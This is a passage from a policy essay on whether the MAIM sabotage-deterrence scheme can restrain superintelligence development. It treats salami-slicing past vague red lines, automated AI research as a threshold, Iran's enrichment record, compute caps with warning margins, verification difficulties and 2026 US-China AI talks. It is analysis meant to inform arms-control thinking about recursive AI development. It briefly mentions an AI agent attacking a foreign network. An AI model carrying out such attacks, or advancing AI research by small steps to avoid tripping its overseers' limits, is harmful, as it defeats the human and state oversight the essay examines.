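Delaney doesn't think this defeats MAIM. He puts the chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment by American superintelligence at about 70 per cent. If it does, he sees about a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. Slicing is only one of his reasons for doubting that China would act, as he thinks it might also fear escalation or expect to catch up.

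Delaney had made a similar criticism earlier with Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, beginning with a clear red line. The established nuclear powers can own the weapons without crossing that line, but everyone knows what a launch means. In AI, Wildeford and Delaney see only a "salami slicing problem". A rival might watch a system being developed in the open and still be unable to judge how threatening it was.

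David Abecassis of MIRI says a red line must be one that the builder has to cross to reach the forbidden result, and that the rival can monitor and explain clearly. He thinks MAIM's line at fully automated AI research comes "as late in the game as one could possibly react". But an earlier line would be hard to place. Training a model to program better also makes it better at AI research, even if the company doesn't intend that. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools.

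Abecassis also finds a circularity in MAIM. States would use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but a state that can't monitor a red line needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

### Does a vague threat still deter?

One of Delaney's two replies to his own argument is that ambiguity can deter. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it knew it could get away with incursions. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. They accept that a threat can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example of a line that would not work.

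Whether a vague red line protects a rival against small steps depends on what the rival reacts to. Suppose the builder's capability starts at 0 and the rival will respond once it passes some fixed level. The builder knows only that this level is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. If the builder jumps straight to 50, the chance of setting off a response is one half. If it takes ten steps of 5, each step is less risky, but the total chance of setting off a response by 50 is still one half. If the rival instead reacts only to single steps larger than 10, the builder can reach 50 in steps of 5 without setting off a response.

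| What makes the rival act | Chance it acts if the builder jumps to 50 | Chance it acts if the builder takes ten steps of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The total passes a fixed level that the builder doesn't know | 50% | 50% |
| A single step is larger than 10 | 100% | 0% |

Small steps fully protect the builder from a rival that compares each step only with the last, but not from one that measures the total change. The parent in Schelling's example, whose child goes into the water little by little, judges each step against the last. Governments may do the same if officials come to treat whatever their rival built last year as normal.

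The examples of Russian aircraft and the power grid don't settle this, because both concern separate acts. A jet that crosses a border leaves again, and the next pilot takes a new risk. But data centres stay, and the rival judges each new one against those already built. Ambiguity therefore probably deters attacks and incursions better than it deters growth.

Delaney also replies that a rival could show where its line is by responding mildly at first. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that early escalation can itself communicate the line when talks have failed.

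For that to work, the builder has to notice the message. If saboteurs corrupt a training run so that the model performs worse than expected, the company may blame its own engineers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone tracing an attack to whoever carried it out, since the risk of sabotage is enough to discourage a project. That may be true, but a builder who mistakes sabotage for bad luck can't learn from it which step went too far.

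Low-level attacks might also become routine. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret and kept building at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, stopped AI development altogether. He admits that the sample is small, and players in a game don't face the consequences of real attacks.

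### Automated research as a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM has a usable line: intelligence recursion. If a rival set a huge fleet of AIs to work on intelligence recursion, they think disruption "would clearly be warranted".

Evidence from 2026 suggests that companies are approaching this point gradually. By August, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research. If the figure kept climbing by a few points a month, no single month would mark the start of recursion. Abecassis predicted this kind of smooth increase. But the figure had been close to zero six months earlier, and a rival would notice a rise that fast, at least while Anthropic publishes the figure. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly add that nobody has tested their line yet, because 26 per cent is a long way from full automation.

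The word "fully" is a more serious problem. Suppose that AI does its share of the research in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed. Research could then go up to 5 times as fast with 80 per cent of the work automated, 10 times with 90 per cent, and 20 times with 95 per cent. The tenfold speed-up that worried Hendrycks and colleagues could arrive while people were still doing a tenth of the work. A company could also keep a person to approve each new design and truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous.

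If recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins, provided they had inspections and a credible threat to enforce them. This gives up much of the original idea, in which each state could deter the other without a treaty, because a line that is early, precise and open to inspection is close to an agreed limit.

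### How Iran went past its limit

Iran accepted such a limit in 2015, in a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that power stations and bombs need, and enrichment raises that share. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. The deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, and it restricted the number and type of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb.

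The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. From the summer of 2019 Iran exceeded the limits in stages, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed each new level within days. The last column of the table shows what share of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done at each level. The figures come from the standard formula and assume that plants leave 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste.

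| Date | Iran's highest enrichment level | Work towards 90 per cent already done |
|---|---|---|
| Limit under the 2015 deal | 3.67% | 64% |
| July 2019 | About 4.5% | 69% |
| January 2021 | 20% | 90% |
| April 2021 | 60% | 98% |

Iran's move from 20 to 60 per cent enrichment took much less work than its move from 4.5 to 20, though it looks like the bigger step. Even uranium at the permitted level had already received more than half of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The cap on enrichment was useful mainly because the deal also limited Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuges.

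In February 2023 a Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, told Congress that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days, down from about a year when the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. By June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which by the agency's rule of thumb was enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

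For almost six years, other states responded without openly attacking the nuclear sites. European governments protested and started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. Israel was widely believed to be behind the killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 and an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant in April 2021. Limited responses like these are supposed to show a state where the line is, but Iran answered them by going further. After the killing, its parliament ordered enrichment to 20 per cent, and within a week of the explosion Iran was enriching to 60 per cent.

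Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent for more than four years, so no new enrichment level set off the attacks. Its stock of this uranium had grown quickly that spring, and nuclear talks with Washington had produced no agreement. Iran had also become much easier to attack, because Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, in the autumn of 2024 and had destroyed much of Iran's air defence that October. In Maass's model, the cost of retaliating fell while the feared loss was rising.

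Iran's steps differ from salami tactics in that it was bargaining openly with a country that had already left the deal. It generally announced its steps, called them reversible, and said it would return to the limits if it got relief from sanctions. A state taking territory slice by slice would prefer its rival to think each step is the last.

The bombing did not settle the matter. Inspectors lost track of the 60 per cent uranium afterwards, and Iran suspended cooperation with them in July 2025. In November 2026 President Trump was still telling Xi Jinping that "Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

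A builder of AI could find some comfort and some warning in this record. Like Germany in the Rhineland, though more gradually, Iran went past an agreed limit on its own soil, and for years nobody openly attacked its plants. Then two stronger countries attacked them within ten days of each other. But the two leading AI powers are less exposed to attack than Iran because both have nuclear weapons.

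A limit on AI would also differ from the limit on uranium enrichment. Ninety per cent was the known danger point for uranium, and civilian users have very little need for 60 per cent, so Iran's choice to enrich to that level was evidence about its intentions. Nobody knows how much compute would be dangerous, and a larger training run could serve hospitals as well as armies. Iran could also have reversed its steps by diluting its uranium or shipping it abroad, as it did with most of its stock in 2015, whereas a company that deletes a model still has researchers who know how to make another.

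### Making a limit hard to creep past

A limit on AI would need a quantity that both sides can measure, and the obvious choice is the compute used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models presumed to carry systemic risk. But better methods get more out of the same compute, so a developer could advance a long way in small steps without breaking a fixed limit. If effective compute per operation doubled every eight months, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would, after two years, permit a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ operations at the start.

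The cap would therefore have to tighten on a schedule. It would also need other rules alongside it, as the enrichment cap did, since a company could split one large run into several or improve its model after training. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of compute in data centres. Inspectors could count these things more easily, though he accepts that an earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits.

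The two sides also have to set the limit well below the level they fear. If a rival needs *t* months to notice a breach and respond, and the builder's effective compute doubles every *T* months, the limit must be lower than the feared level by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*).

| Time the rival needs to notice and respond | Margin if effective compute doubles every 4 months | Margin if it doubles every 2 months |
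|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 64 times |

These doubling times are only illustrations, but they show that warning time can shrink without anyone cheating. An eightfold margin gives the rival a year of warning at the slower pace and six months at the faster one. If AI speeds up its own development, a limit that was safe when the two sides signed it could become unsafe even if both obey it.

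Governments also need a response they would use against a small breach. The Iran deal had a powerful one, known as snapback, which let a party restore all the earlier United Nations sanctions without a veto. That was too severe a response to a few hundred grams of uranium over the limit. Britain, France and Germany did not use it until August 2025, two months after the bombing and weeks before it was due to expire.

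A graded response would match the penalty to the breach. For example, a country that exceeded a compute cap by 10 per cent might have to shut down the same amount of compute for the following year. If the penalty applied automatically, nobody would have to decide whether a small breach was worth a crisis. Delaney stresses verification above all, because a country that isn't confident its rival is complying has a reason to break out first.

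### AI in the arms-control dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe are most pessimistic about verification. Their 2023 paper, *Dual Use Deception*, gives two tests for whether states can control a technology that has both military and civilian uses: how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If the two versions look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is deeply integrated, a close look reveals far more than the agreement covers. States rarely reach agreements on technologies that fail both tests, and Vaynman and Volpe call this area the dead zone.

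In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they place AI there. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks and aircraft. Inspectors of an AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. The two authors therefore reject proposals for an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear one.

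A limit on compute might avoid part of this problem, because inspectors would count machines instead of reading code. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a large training cluster as a physical industrial installation, which makes it easier to monitor. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so inspectors would struggle to check whether one declared training run had stayed under a threshold. Capping how many chips a country has would require less disclosure than capping what it does with them, though it would restrict the economy much more bluntly.

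Vaynman and Volpe think governments can make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets used similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the military had moved its missiles into hardened underground silos while civilian rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could see the difference. They propose an AI cartel that would try to separate military AI from civilian AI in a similar way. Its members would share military AI only with countries that accepted the same rules, much as nuclear suppliers require inspections.

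Iran's example supports one part of their case. They argue that Iran found a secret weapons programme harder to hide because it had already accepted inspections. But the cartel would regulate how armed forces adopt AI, not general capability. A government could sign up, mark every declared military system as required, and go on enlarging its data centres every month. It could also put unmarked civilian models to military use, and the markings on declared systems would not reveal that.

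### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and the two governments started a new dialogue in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place within their regular trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, both economic officials, led it.

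Xi visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration uses that phrase for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the sense that worries Hendrycks and Khoja.

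On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings. An incident channel could help with that by letting each government ask the other about a failed training run or an AI agent's attack on a foreign network before assuming the worst. It would be less useful against creep, because building a data centre slightly larger than the last one would not count as an incident.

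Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

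A promise in this form would be easy to wear down. Each side could decide for itself which operations were "major", and a commander might count as involved after spending ten seconds on a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned VOA that officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments set clear limits. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, that people and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle is just as hard to verify, but a decision to launch a nuclear weapon is much harder to divide into small steps.

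The two presidents left Shenzhen before the November round of US-China AI talks. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported on 21 November that both governments had confirmed the talks for the 27th. A cap on compute would be a surprising result, since Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and Trump told the gathering in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology.
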